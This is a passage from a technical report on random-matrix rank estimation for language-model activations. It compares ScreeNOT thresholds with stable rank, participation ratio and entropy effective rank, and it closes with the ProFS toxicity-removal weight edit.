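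If $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum of the eigenvalues stays bounded as the layer gets wider, so a fixed number of directions can hold most of the variance. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the sum keeps growing, and the number of directions needed to hold any given share of the variance grows in proportion to the layer's width. For example, with $\alpha=0.8$, it takes about 59 percent of the directions in a very wide layer to hold 90 percent of the variance.

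The tail breaks the fixed-rank assumption if it is signal, and treating it as noise breaks the finite-edge assumption instead. Suppose the tail is noise with $\alpha=0.8$, scaled so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1. The largest eigenvalue is then $p^{0.8}$, which is 776 for 4,096 neurons and 1,351 for 8,192. It keeps growing as the layer gets wider, so the spectrum has no finite edge. If the largest eigenvalue is held fixed, nearly all the others shrink to zero as the matrix grows, and Donoho and colleagues explicitly exclude noise whose singular values all collapse to zero in this way.

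Real layers have a finite width, and a power law that fits part of a spectrum may not fit the rest. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) fitted the exponent over positions 100 to 200 for models with 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36 layers and 400 to 800 for 48 layers. They used later positions for larger models because they expect those models to have more learned features at the top of the spectrum, followed by an "unresolved" tail. These fits don't show whether a noise floor begins further down. With enough tokens, a floor of white noise would be easy to recognize because its singular values would be almost equal, whereas singular values that follow a power law with $\alpha=0.8$ fall by 43 percent between positions 1,000 and 4,000.

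### When the rank grows with the matrix

If the tail is signal, its rank grows with the matrix, so the usual detection limit no longer applies. Forner and colleagues found that signals must be stronger to stand out in this case.

Their result extends the earlier equation for $G(t)$, which for white noise alone can be written as $G=1/\bigl(t(1-\gamma G)-(1-\gamma)\bigr)$. With a signal of any rank, the equation becomes an average over the squared singular values $s$ of the signal, including zeros for the directions without any:

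$$G=\left\langle\frac{1}{t(1-\gamma G)-(1-\gamma)-\dfrac{s}{1-\gamma G}}\right\rangle_s.$$

If a fixed fraction of the $s$ are above zero, they change $G$ everywhere, so the signal and the noise no longer contribute separately to the spectrum.

When all the signals have equal strength $x$ and the rank is a small fraction $\rho=r/p$ of the columns, a gap opens between the signals and the noise bulk at

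$$x^2\approx\sqrt\gamma\left(1+\tfrac32(1+\sqrt\gamma)^{2/3}\rho^{1/3}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.25$, the required signal strength rises from 0.71 to 0.77 when just one column in a thousand carries a signal. As $\rho$ increases, it reaches a maximum and then falls. When nearly every direction has a signal, the few without one are the outliers, and they lie below the main band.

Forner and colleagues also consider a case closer to a power-law activation spectrum. They gave every direction some signal, with the density of squared singular values proportional to $1/s^2$ between 0.1 and 10 (roughly $\alpha=1$), and then added white noise. In both theory and simulations with 1,000 columns, the upper part of the resulting spectrum still followed the power law. No singular value in such a matrix marks the end of the signal, because every direction contains some.

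### A noiseless spectrum that ScreeNOT would cut

The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows what ScreeNOT does with a pure power law. Let the singular values be $y_i=i^{-0.4}$, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.8$, and suppose there is no noise. The best hard threshold would keep every direction and have zero loss.

ScreeNOT replaces the top $k$ values with an imputed noise edge. For large $k$, the $(k+1)$-th value is about $k^{-0.4}$ and the $(2k+1)$-th is about $(2k)^{-0.4}$, so the highest imputed value is

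$$\tilde y_1\approx k^{-0.4}\left(1+\frac{1-2^{-0.4}}{2^{2/3}-1}\right)\approx1.41\,k^{-0.4}.$$

The threshold is always above $\tilde y_1$. To be kept, the $i$-th singular value must therefore satisfy

$$i^{-0.4}>1.41\,k^{-0.4},\qquad\text{or}\qquad i<1.41^{-2.5}\,k\approx0.42\,k.$$

ScreeNOT can keep at most about 21 directions if the user sets $k=50$, and about 84 if the user sets $k=200$. The actual counts are slightly lower because the threshold is just above the highest imputed value. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, those 21 directions would hold 22 percent of the matrix's total squared size, and the 84 directions would hold 35 percent. ScreeNOT would discard the rest, although all of it is signal.

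Other exponents give similar ceilings:

| Eigenvalue exponent $\alpha$ | Singular values fall as | Ceiling as a share of $k$ | Ceiling for $k=50$ | Ceiling for $k=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $i^{-0.25}$ | 38% | 19 | 76 |
| 0.8 | $i^{-0.4}$ | 42% | 21 | 84 |
| 1.0 | $i^{-0.5}$ | 45% | 22 | 89 |
| 1.2 | $i^{-0.6}$ | 47% | 23 | 93 |

The ceiling is proportional to $k$ because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Wherever the user puts the bound, the values just below it look like the top of a noise bulk, and the formula extends that bulk upwards, so the bound determines the count. The count here is always below half of $k$, so a count well below the bound doesn't show that the bound had no effect.

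The white-noise rule based on the median singular value does not require $k$, but it also fails on this spectrum. If tokens far outnumber neurons, it keeps every singular value more than 1.41 times the median, about 860 of the 4,096 directions. For $k=50$, the two methods' rank estimates differ by a factor of about 40, although the data contain no noise.

### Random signal directions against huge coordinates

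The theorems also assume that the signal's singular vectors point in random directions, so that each signal is spread over many neurons and inputs. But some of the strongest structure in language models is concentrated on a single neuron and a few tokens.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of extreme values. A massive activation is a huge value at one coordinate of one token's vector, and very few tokens have any. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large for many tokens. The paper identifies 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them are at the coordinates of the massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that extreme values in layer outputs occur in a fixed set of coordinates, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These values persist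 from the shallow layers through the middle ones and fade near the last layer.

Newer models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran about 19.5 million tokens through 24 models from eight families. They counted a value as massive if it was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size of the numbers in the same vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. In Qwen3-8B, the largest value was 17,664 and the median size in that token's vector was 3.14. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 696,320 and 31.2.

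A single massive activation can produce a singular value far above the bulk. For example, a matrix of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 neurons filled with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 has its bulk edge at about 95. The median absolute value of its entries is 0.67, so a massive activation would be at least 670 and would create a singular value about seven times the edge. Centring hardly helps, because a value that occurs at only a few tokens contributes little to the average row.

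This violation has a limited effect in the case of the huge coordinates. They are so strong that any cutoff would keep them, and ScreeNOT discards the top $k$ singular values before estimating the noise. They do inflate the count by a few directions and use up part of the rank bound $k$. If the noise is white and Gaussian, the direction of the signal doesn't matter.

The assumption matters more for moderate signals when some neurons are noisier than others. Suppose half the neurons have noise variance 1 and the rest have variance 10, and there are many more tokens than neurons. A signal with variance 5 on a single noisy neuron gives a total variance of 15, which is above the noise. The same signal on a quiet neuron gives a total of 6, which is hidden below the noisy neurons' variance of 10. A formula that depends only on the signal's strength can't predict both results.

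Massive activations also make rounding error uneven. Near 17,664, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 128 apart, so rounding can change a value by up to 64. In Qwen3-8B, 64 is about 20 times the median size of the numbers in the same vector.

### Stray outliers and the dominant mean

ScreeNOT assumes that no noise singular value lies above the bulk. In activation matrices, the largest singular value often comes from something researchers don't want to count.

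The mean activation vector is one source of strong singular directions. In the deepest layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Cao and colleagues found that it had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the strongest singular direction. The mean grew during training, and by the end it accounted for a median of about 95 percent of the squared size of the largest activations in deep layers. Subtracting the mean from each row removes this component exactly.

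Another source is the first token of each text, which models often mark with a special beginning-of-sequence symbol. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector forces a large singular value. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value then satisfies

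$$y_1^2\ge M+aR,$$

where $a$ is the average squared cosine between the first token's vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The proof multiplies the matrix by a unit vector along the first token's direction. The first row contributes $M$ to the squared length of the result, the other rows contribute $aR$, and no direction can give more than $y_1^2$.

In middle layers, the first token's vector was often thousands of times longer than the rest, and in Pythia 410M the matrix for each text was close to rank one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The length of that token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others.

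Whether these directions violate the assumption depends on what counts as signal. If signal is anything that isn't random, the first token's direction is a rank-one signal and the assumption holds. If signal is only information about the text's content, the direction is a noise outlier, and ScreeNOT will count it towards the rank. Dropping the first token of each text and centring the matrix avoids much of the problem under either definition.

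### Independence against nonlinear layers

The model requires noise that is independent of the signal. Even if a layer received a signal with independent noise added, its computations would make the noise depend on the signal.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the noise level after the ReLU depend on the signal. When a neuron receives a signal of $3$ plus noise of standard deviation 1, nearly all the noise passes through, but when the signal is $-3$, the output is almost always exactly zero and the noise is lost.

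Normalization has a similar effect. Transformers commonly rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the next computation, so a strong signal shrinks everything else in the vector. Tokens with strong signals then have less noise than tokens with weak ones.

These examples don't show how large the error in ScreeNOT's threshold would be. Some of the dependence may only give tokens different noise levels, which can still produce a well-behaved bulk of singular values. But the formula for how much noise inflates a signal's singular value was derived for independent noise, and no theorem guarantees that it holds for activations after a nonlinear layer.

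### Which correlations ScreeNOT tolerates

Noise can be correlated between neurons or between neighbouring tokens without violating ScreeNOT's assumptions, as long as its singular values still form a bulk without outliers.

Correlations cause trouble when a large part of the matrix shares them. Suppose that every token in a document has the same added vector, representing the document's topic. If the tokens come from three long documents, the topics add at most three directions, or two after centring, which stand above the bulk and count as signal. If the tokens come from hundreds of short documents, the topics add hundreds of directions, which may form part of the bulk. The same kind of correlation can therefore count as signal in one dataset and noise in another, depending only on how the researcher collected the tokens.

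ScreeNOT's theorems don't cover a power-law correlation between neurons, because its largest variances have no finite limit relative to the rest.

### Is the bulk meaningless?

Even if a cutoff finds the edge of a bulk correctly, the directions below it may be important to the network's computation, because variance is an imperfect guide to importance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to classify inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The network used both in the same way in its final layer, but in the layer before it, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. Most methods would still detect a feature with 5 percent of the variance, but in a network with thousands of features, the same bias could push some useful ones below the detection limit.

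The shape of the spectrum's tail also reflects how a model is learning. Liu and colleagues measured the tail's exponent early in training for models with different batch sizes, then counted how many tokens each model needed to reach a target loss. Flatter tails went with faster learning. Within each family of 12-layer models, the rank correlation between the exponent and the number of tokens averaged 0.97, and it averaged 0.95 for the larger models. The exponent was predictive mainly in deep layers, and the relationship was weak or inconsistent in early and middle ones. These results do not show that any particular direction in the tail is useful.

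The most direct evidence about small singular values comes from weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The law is clearly justified here because training starts from random weights that follow it. After training, some matrices had singular values above the bulk, as expected, but some also had values below it.

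The researchers then checked whether these unusual directions were related to the activations. They compared each singular vector of a weight matrix with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of its input activations, and recorded the largest overlap. In one BERT matrix, this overlap was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.12 for a random direction in 768 dimensions. It was much lower inside the bulk. The singular values of Pythia's attention-output matrix stayed within the bulk, and its singular vectors had almost no overlap with the eigenvectors.

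Removing singular values from the weights confirmed that both the largest and the smallest matter. In some of Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt text prediction more than removing a tenth from the middle. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, published in 2025, reports that removing values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range did far more damage than removing values inside it. The smallest values were especially important after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell sharply when Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and then removed these values, but it hardly changed when they removed them before fine-tuning.

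Small singular values can also be learned. The singular values of a random non-square weight matrix all start well above zero, and training can lower one of them, which makes the layer suppress one direction of its input relative to the rest. A rule that keeps only the singular values above a cutoff would discard that information.

These results don't show that weak directions in activations are equally important. The overlap test takes the best match among all the activation eigenvectors, so a weight direction with a small singular value may match a direction in which the activations vary a lot. For weights, the results support treating the middle of the bulk as mostly unlearned, but activations have no comparable random starting point, since even an untrained network can pass on the structure of its inputs.

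## When does the estimate differ from simpler rank measures?

Many researchers skip the noise model and summarize the singular values directly. Common summaries are numerical rank, variance-explained rank, stable rank, participation ratio and entropy effective rank. These often differ by a factor of 10 or more from one another and from the number of singular values that a random-matrix threshold retains.

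### Five summaries of a spectrum

Each measure starts from the singular values $y_1\ge y_2\ge\dots\ge y_p$ of the centred matrix. Most of them then turn the values into shares, either of the total variance or of the sum of the singular values:

$$w_i=\frac{y_i^2}{\sum_j y_j^2},\qquad q_i=\frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Squaring the singular values gives more weight to the strong directions. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the weaker direction has 1 percent of the variance but 9 percent of the sum of the singular values.

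| Measure | Definition | Built from | Value for $r$ equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | number of $y_i$ above $\tau y_1$, with a small $\tau$ such as 0.01 | singular values | $r$ |
| Variance-explained rank | smallest $k$ with $w_1+\dots+w_k\ge 0.9$ (or another share) | squares | $0.9r$, rounded up |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i y_i^2\,/\,y_1^2=1/w_1$ | squares | $r$ |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i y_i^2\right)^2/\sum_i y_i^4=1/\sum_i w_i^2$ | squares | $r$ |
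| Entropy effective rank | $\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right)$ | singular values | $r$ |

The entropy in the last formula is largest when all the shares are equal, and its exponential is the number of equally weighted directions that would have the same entropy. Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced this measure in *The Effective Rank* for problems in which an algorithm adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Gradient descent can't minimize the exact rank, because the rank jumps between whole numbers, but this measure changes continuously. Roy and Vetterli proved that the measure never exceeds the exact rank and equals it only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

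Several of the measures belong to one family, which uses an entropy named after Alfréd Rényi:

$$R_a=\Bigl(\sum_i w_i^a\Bigr)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

$R_0$ is the exact rank, $R_2$ is the participation ratio, and $R_a$ approaches the stable rank as $a$ grows. As $a$ approaches 1, $R_a$ approaches the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. For any matrix, $R_a$ never increases with $a$, because a larger $a$ gives the strongest directions more weight.

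The differences can be large even with plenty of data. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) analyzed 617,180 people's answers to a questionnaire that measures 30 personality traits. The entropy of the variance shares gave 17.5 dimensions, the participation ratio 10.8 and the stable rank 4.4.

### One name, several formulas

Researchers also differ in which matrix they use, since Roy and Vetterli's formula takes the singular values of any matrix. Wang and colleagues used the activation matrix. *NeuroLens* (2026), a study of brain recordings made over many days, uses the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are proportional to the squares $y_i^2$. In the six-direction example from the section on white noise, with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the effective rank is about 950 for the activation matrix and about 640 for its covariance matrix.

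The stable rank has the same problem. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes it from the covariance matrix of a vision transformer's activations, which amounts to using fourth powers of the singular values. In the six-direction example, this lowers the stable rank from 11 to 1.1. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, which is 106 in the example. If a paper reports an effective rank without its formula, the same activations could have given 950, 640 or 106.

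### The measures on the six-direction example

The signal in this example has six directions, with strengths 10, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.9 and 0.6, and the threshold with the lowest squared-error loss keeps three of them. The table shows each measure's value for this matrix, for noise alone, and for the same data without the strongest signal direction. The values are approximate and assume a large matrix.

| Measure | Noise alone | All six signals | Without the strongest signal |
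|---|---|---|---|
| Retained count | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 444 | 11 | 190 |
| Participation ratio | 800 | 106 | 786 |
| 90%-variance rank | 760 | 740 | 760 |
| Entropy effective rank | 965 | 950 | 965 |
| Numerical rank ($\tau=0.01$) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Removing the strongest signal lowers the retained count by one. The threshold depends on the noise bulk, which stays the same, so the method keeps or drops every other component as before.

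Removing the strongest signal raises the stable rank from 11 to 190. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Removing the signal reduces the sum, initially about 1,108, by only 9 percent, but reduces the largest square from about 101 to 5.3.

The participation ratio rises for a similar reason. The strongest direction has 9 percent of the variance but contributes 89 percent of the sum of fourth powers in the denominator. Removing it shrinks the denominator by a factor of nine and the numerator by only 17 percent. Both measures rise when a signal disappears because they depend on how evenly the variance is spread, and the remaining variance is mostly evenly spread noise.

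The strong signal barely changes the 90%-variance rank or the entropy effective rank. Noise accounts for about 90 percent of the variance in this matrix, so reaching 90 percent takes hundreds of noise directions with or without the strong signal. The entropy measure uses unsquared singular values, and the strongest direction contributes only 1 percent of their sum.

Numerical rank can't separate the signal from the noise here either, because even the weakest noise value, 0.5, is far above the cutoff of 0.1. Raising $\tau$ to 0.1 would reduce the count from 1,000 to about 440. But the cutoff is a fraction of the largest singular value, so removing the strongest signal would then return the count to 1,000.

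None of these numbers is close to the true rank of 6. The participation ratio in the six-direction example is 106, but the top 106 directions explain only about 28 percent of the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the top D directions, where D is the participation ratio, typically explained 70 to 80 percent.

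### Many weak directions

Noise in thousands of directions can add up to more than the signal. If the layer had 2,000 neurons instead of 1,000, and the researcher collected 8,000 inputs instead of 4,000, the same six signals would still give a retained count of 3. But the participation ratio would rise from 106 to about 350 and the stable rank from 11 to about 21, because the added neurons bring more noise. These two measures can therefore differ between layers of different widths even when the signals are identical.

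All five measures also ignore the overall scale of the data, so data with very little spread can still have a high dimension. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about twelve topics and turned the answers into vectors. Within each model, the metaphors about time varied the least. Yet time had the second-highest effective rank and the highest participation ratio of the twelve topics. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and the small differences among them pointed in many directions.

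### A dominant direction or an uncentred mean

Forgetting to centre the matrix adds one very strong direction. In the six-direction example, suppose the mean vector is four times as long as the noise in a typical activation vector. The retained count rises from 3 to 4. The stable rank and participation ratio both fall to about 1.1, and the 90%-variance rank falls from 740 to 1. The entropy effective rank falls to about 620, and the numerical rank falls from 1,000 to about 160 because its cutoff rises with the largest singular value.

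The retained count therefore has the smallest error, since it counts the mean as just one extra direction. The mean can dominate the other measures so much that they barely reflect the rest of the matrix. Even after centring, a few tokens with enormous activations can have the same effect.

*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports both the stable rank and the entropy effective rank of layer activations because the stable rank is sensitive to a single dominant direction, while the entropy effective rank is more sensitive to how many directions have a non-trivial share of the spectrum. A low stable rank with a high entropy effective rank suggests one strong direction and a long tail of weaker ones, but you can't tell from these two numbers whether the tail is noise.

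### Slowly decaying spectra

The measures disagree even more on a power law. Take the noiseless spectrum from the previous section, with $y_i=i^{-0.4}$ and 4,096 neurons:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank | 22 |
| Participation ratio | 212 |
| 90%-variance rank | 2,650 |
| Entropy effective rank | 3,550 |
| Numerical rank ($\tau=0.01$) | 4,096 |

Retained counts don't settle the matter: on this spectrum, ScreeNOT with $k=50$ keeps at most about 21 directions and the white-noise rule about 860.

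A power-law spectrum has no natural cutoff, so the value of each rank measure depends on how it weights the tail. Here the participation ratio and the entropy effective rank differ by a factor of 17, even though both are calculated correctly. For such a spectrum, the exponent and the range over which the power law fits describe the activations better than any single count.

### Too few inputs

The participation ratio is too low when there are few inputs. Suppose that every centred activation vector has about the same squared length $L$, and that the participation ratio would be $D$ with unlimited inputs. The sum $\sum_i y_i^4$ equals the sum of squared dot products over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. For two different inputs, the average squared dot product is $L^2/D$. For an input paired with itself, it is $L^2$, which is $D$ times larger. With $n$ inputs,

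$$\sum_i y_i^4\approx nL^2+n(n-1)\frac{L^2}{D}.$$

Since $\sum_i y_i^2=nL$, the participation ratio is approximately given by

$$\frac1{\text{PR}}\approx\frac1n+\frac1D.$$

If $D$ is 200, a researcher would measure about 40 with 50 inputs, about 143 with 500, and about 196 with 10,000.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general law for recordings that also sample the neurons, as brain recordings do. It adds a term $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of neurons. For white noise, whose dimension grows without limit as the matrix grows in both directions, the law gives $1/(1/4000+1/1000)=800$, which matches the table's value for noise alone.

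Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out the terms that pair an input or a neuron with itself. This makes the estimates of the numerator and the denominator unbiased, though their ratio still has a small bias. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate was close to 50 over a wide range of numbers of inputs and neurons. On four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and people, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they discarded more of the data, while the ordinary estimate fell.

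They also tested activations of 4,096 neurons in Llama 3, using the last token of each sentence for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was far too low in every layer. It still correctly rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it missed finer differences between layers. Correcting for the sampling of neurons made almost no difference, as expected when all the neurons have been recorded.

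Chun and colleagues can also remove measurement noise by multiplying values from two separate recordings of the same inputs. This helps with brain recordings but not with neural networks, whose activations don't vary between runs.

The other measures also depend on sample size, because a small sample spreads the singular values. *NeuroLens* used the same number of trials from each day to keep this effect from distorting its comparisons. Del Giudice recommends correcting the eigenvalues first by shrinking the large ones and raising the small ones. Random-matrix thresholds already account for this spreading, since the bulk edge depends on the aspect ratio.

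### Comparing each measure with its value for noise

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) argues that a rank measure means little unless the reader also knows its value for noise. The paper measures the update that fine-tuning adds to each weight matrix and does not study activations.

Altaf fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model. These are the averages for Qwen after instruction tuning, as fractions of the largest possible rank:

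| Measure | Update | Noise | Distance below noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90%-variance rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update looks almost like noise by numerical rank, as Altaf first concluded, but it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both descriptions are accurate because the strongest direction has 4.2 percent of the squared size, compared with 0.6 percent in noise, while most of the rest is in a long tail.

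Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Numerical rank was 91 to 99 percent of the maximum, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Every update had tens to hundreds of singular values above the largest expected from a Gaussian matrix of the same size. Counting singular values above the noise edge would therefore have identified many directions in updates that look diffuse by numerical rank.

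Numerical rank can also count singular values produced by rounding error. In two late training stages of the model OLMo 2, it counted 91 and 92 percent of the update's singular values, but only 13 and 3 percent were larger than simulated rounding error could produce.

An update can be more concentrated than noise without being meaningful. The scrambled articles, from which a model could learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update in both models. The difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of a real fine-tuning update. Altaf therefore recommends comparing an update with other trained matrices as well as with noise.

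When most of a weight matrix stays the same, its effective rank can barely change even though the model's behavior changes greatly. Earlier researchers had found that the effective rank of the full weights hardly changes after a model's initial training, and took this as evidence that later training is superficial. Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B, the same size as the real update from later training. The effective rank changed by 0.5 percent, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13 percent and produced a working assistant.

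The noise value depends on the shape of the matrix as well as the measure. For an $n\times p$ matrix of white noise, the stable rank is about

$$\frac{np}{(\sqrt n+\sqrt p)^2},$$

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and 44 percent for 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. It approaches the maximum when inputs far outnumber neurons. A researcher comparing activation matrices of different shapes would have to compute a separate baseline for each.

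### The effective rank of attention outputs

The simpler measures are most convincing when they all rank the matrices in the same order. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have an entropy effective rank of about 60 percent of the layer's width, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared across layers, datasets, and models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Attention outputs also had the lowest numerical rank and needed the fewest directions to recover the model's performance.

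Wang and colleagues traced much of the gap to the output projection, the weight matrix that combines the results of the attention heads. The variance of its output along a direction is the variance of its input along a corresponding direction, multiplied by how much the projection amplifies that variance. The projection amplifies some directions much less than others, so variance is concentrated in fewer directions in its output than in its input.

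This comparison also helped researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are "dead", meaning they never activate. In Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoders had more dead features where the activations had a lower effective rank. Wang and colleagues then initialized the features in the subspace spanned by the activations' strongest directions and used an optimizer suited to sparse training. With both changes, the share of dead features in an autoencoder with a million features fell from 87 percent to below 1 percent.

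An effective rank near 90 percent for the residual stream could come from a mostly noisy layer or from one in which every direction carries signal. The effective rank would be close to 100 percent for white noise with 10 million inputs, and it is 87 percent for the noiseless power law above.

### Effective ranks of complex networks

*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) uses both thresholds and simpler rank measures in a study of 679 real networks, including maps of brain wiring, food webs and social networks. Each matrix contains the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, so the results are not about activations.

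Thibeault and colleagues computed seven effective ranks for real networks. Two come from random-matrix theory. One counts the singular values above Gavish and Donoho's threshold, and the other counts those that optimal shrinkage leaves above zero. The exact rank was often close to the number of nodes, but the stable rank was generally below 10 percent of that number. They conclude that singular values fall quickly in most real networks. They also warn that the effective ranks are often too large a fraction of the number of nodes to ignore, so assuming a low rank without checking can oversimplify a system.

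For any matrix, they prove that

$$\text{stable rank}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i y_i}{y_1}\;\le\;\text{entropy effective rank}\;\le\;\text{exact rank}.$$

The first inequality holds because $y_i/y_1$ is at most 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. A retained count has no fixed place in this ordering. It is 3 in the six-direction example, where the stable rank is 11, but the white-noise rule retains 860 directions on the power-law spectrum, where the stable rank is 22. A low stable rank therefore doesn't bound the number of directions a threshold will keep.

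### When the measures agree

All the measures agree if the signals are about equally strong and everything else is negligible, but they differ in how small everything else must be. If the 4,000-by-1,000 noise matrix contains six signals, each with a strength of about 100, the stable rank is 6.1, the participation ratio is 6.2, and the 90%-variance rank and the retained count are both 6.

The entropy effective rank is still about 270 because the other 994 singular values, each close to 1, add up to more than the six strong ones. Even with signals of strength 1,000, it would be about 18. Numerical rank with a 1 percent cutoff would be about 450 at a strength of 100 and exactly 6 at 1,000.

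Truong and Phan observed a similar split in real activations. They trained small networks with 512-neuron layers to recognize handwritten digits for 600 passes through the data. They then compared the activations after 200 passes with those 135 to 160 passes later. Between these two points, the activations for each digit contracted towards a single point, a process called neural collapse. With ten digits, fully collapsed activations vary in at most nine directions after centring.

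Over this period, the numerical rank with $\tau=0.0001$ fell from 120 to 50 in one network, from 138 to 50 in another and from 105 to 45 in a third. The participation ratio stayed between 7.0 and 8.0 in all three. Averaged over the networks, about 7 to 12 directions explained most of the variance at both the start and the end. Truong and Phan conclude that the collapse mainly removed weak directions around a small set of strong ones that already existed. They needed several measures to see this, because they would have noticed almost no change from the participation ratio alone and might have concluded from the numerical rank alone that the main structure had shrunk by more than half.

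### The case for the simpler measures

Del Giudice argues that these measures have a different purpose from methods that count components. They describe the whole pattern of variation without separating signal from noise, so they don't need a noise model or a rank bound. This is an advantage for activations, where it is unclear what counts as noise. A researcher can compute the participation ratio of a layer without claiming that its weak directions are meaningless.

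They also change smoothly, which makes them useful for following a network through training or comparing many layers. Del Giudice notes that the count from a method such as parallel analysis can depend on minor fluctuations in the data. The same is true of a count based on a threshold. In the six-direction example, increasing the fourth signal from 1.30 to 1.31 would raise the retained count from 3 to 4 but change the participation ratio by less than 0.01.

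The drawback of a smooth measure is that it can change very little when a real direction is lost. Removing the second-strongest signal, which has a strength of 2, lowers the retained count from 3 to 2 but lowers the participation ratio only from 106.4 to 105.9, a change that a researcher would probably dismiss.

The best measure depends on the comparison. Del Giudice recommends the entropy of the variance shares for general use, and considers the stable rank too insensitive for most purposes because it depends only on the strongest direction's share of the variance. The stable rank showed the largest gap between fine-tuning updates and noise in Altaf's comparison, but Altaf treats this as a warning that the answer depends on the measure, not as a reason to prefer one measure. In activations, a dominant mean or a few tokens with huge activations can determine the stable rank, so it is informative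 only after the researcher has dealt with them.

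## What have these thresholds shown when applied to real networks?

Researchers have rarely used these thresholds on activations. The toxicity edit by Uppaal and colleagues appears to be the only published use of ScreeNOT on a language model's activations, and a search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applied Gavish and Donoho's threshold to them. Most other work that compares activations with the Marchenko–Pastur law comes from one group at the University of Illinois Chicago, which has used the law to compress networks, detect unreliable answers and block attacks. These methods often perform well, but the experiments provide little evidence that their cutoffs are in the right place.

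### A weight edit that removes toxic directions

Uppaal and colleagues call their method ProFS, short for Projection Filter for Subspaces. It starts from pairs of sentences with the same opening, one non-toxic and one toxic. For each layer that it edits, ProFS takes five steps:

1. Run both sentences of every pair through the model and record the vector at the last token. This gives a matrix $X^+$ for the toxic sentences and $X^-$ for the others, with one row per pair.
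2. Subtract one from the other to get $T=X^+-X^-$.
3. Average the non-toxic vectors to get $\mu$, and remove the part of each row of $T$ that lies along $\mu$.
4. Take the SVD and keep the top $r$ directions, $v_1,\dots,v_r$.
5. Replace the weights $W$ that produce the MLP's output with $\left(I-\sum_i v_iv_i^\top\right)W$.

After the edit, these weights can't add anything to the residual stream along the $r$ directions. The model needs no retraining, and its architecture stays the same.

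The signal-plus-noise model behind the method treats each sentence's vector as the sum of a part along $\mu$ for frequent words, a toxic part, a context part and noise. The two sentences in a pair share their context, so subtraction cancels it. Removing $\mu$ then leaves

$$T=FB^\top+G,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, $F$ gives the amount of each direction in each pair, and $G$ is noise. If the model is right, the rank of the signal is the number of toxic directions.

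The topic directions described earlier show that the context doesn't cancel completely in practice. They were the third and fourth singular vectors in layer 14 of GPT-2 medium. In layer 16, the third vector matched sexual and violent words, and only the fourth looked neutral. ScreeNOT counts a topic direction as signal if it is strong enough, so even a perfect count of signal directions could exceed the number of toxic ones.

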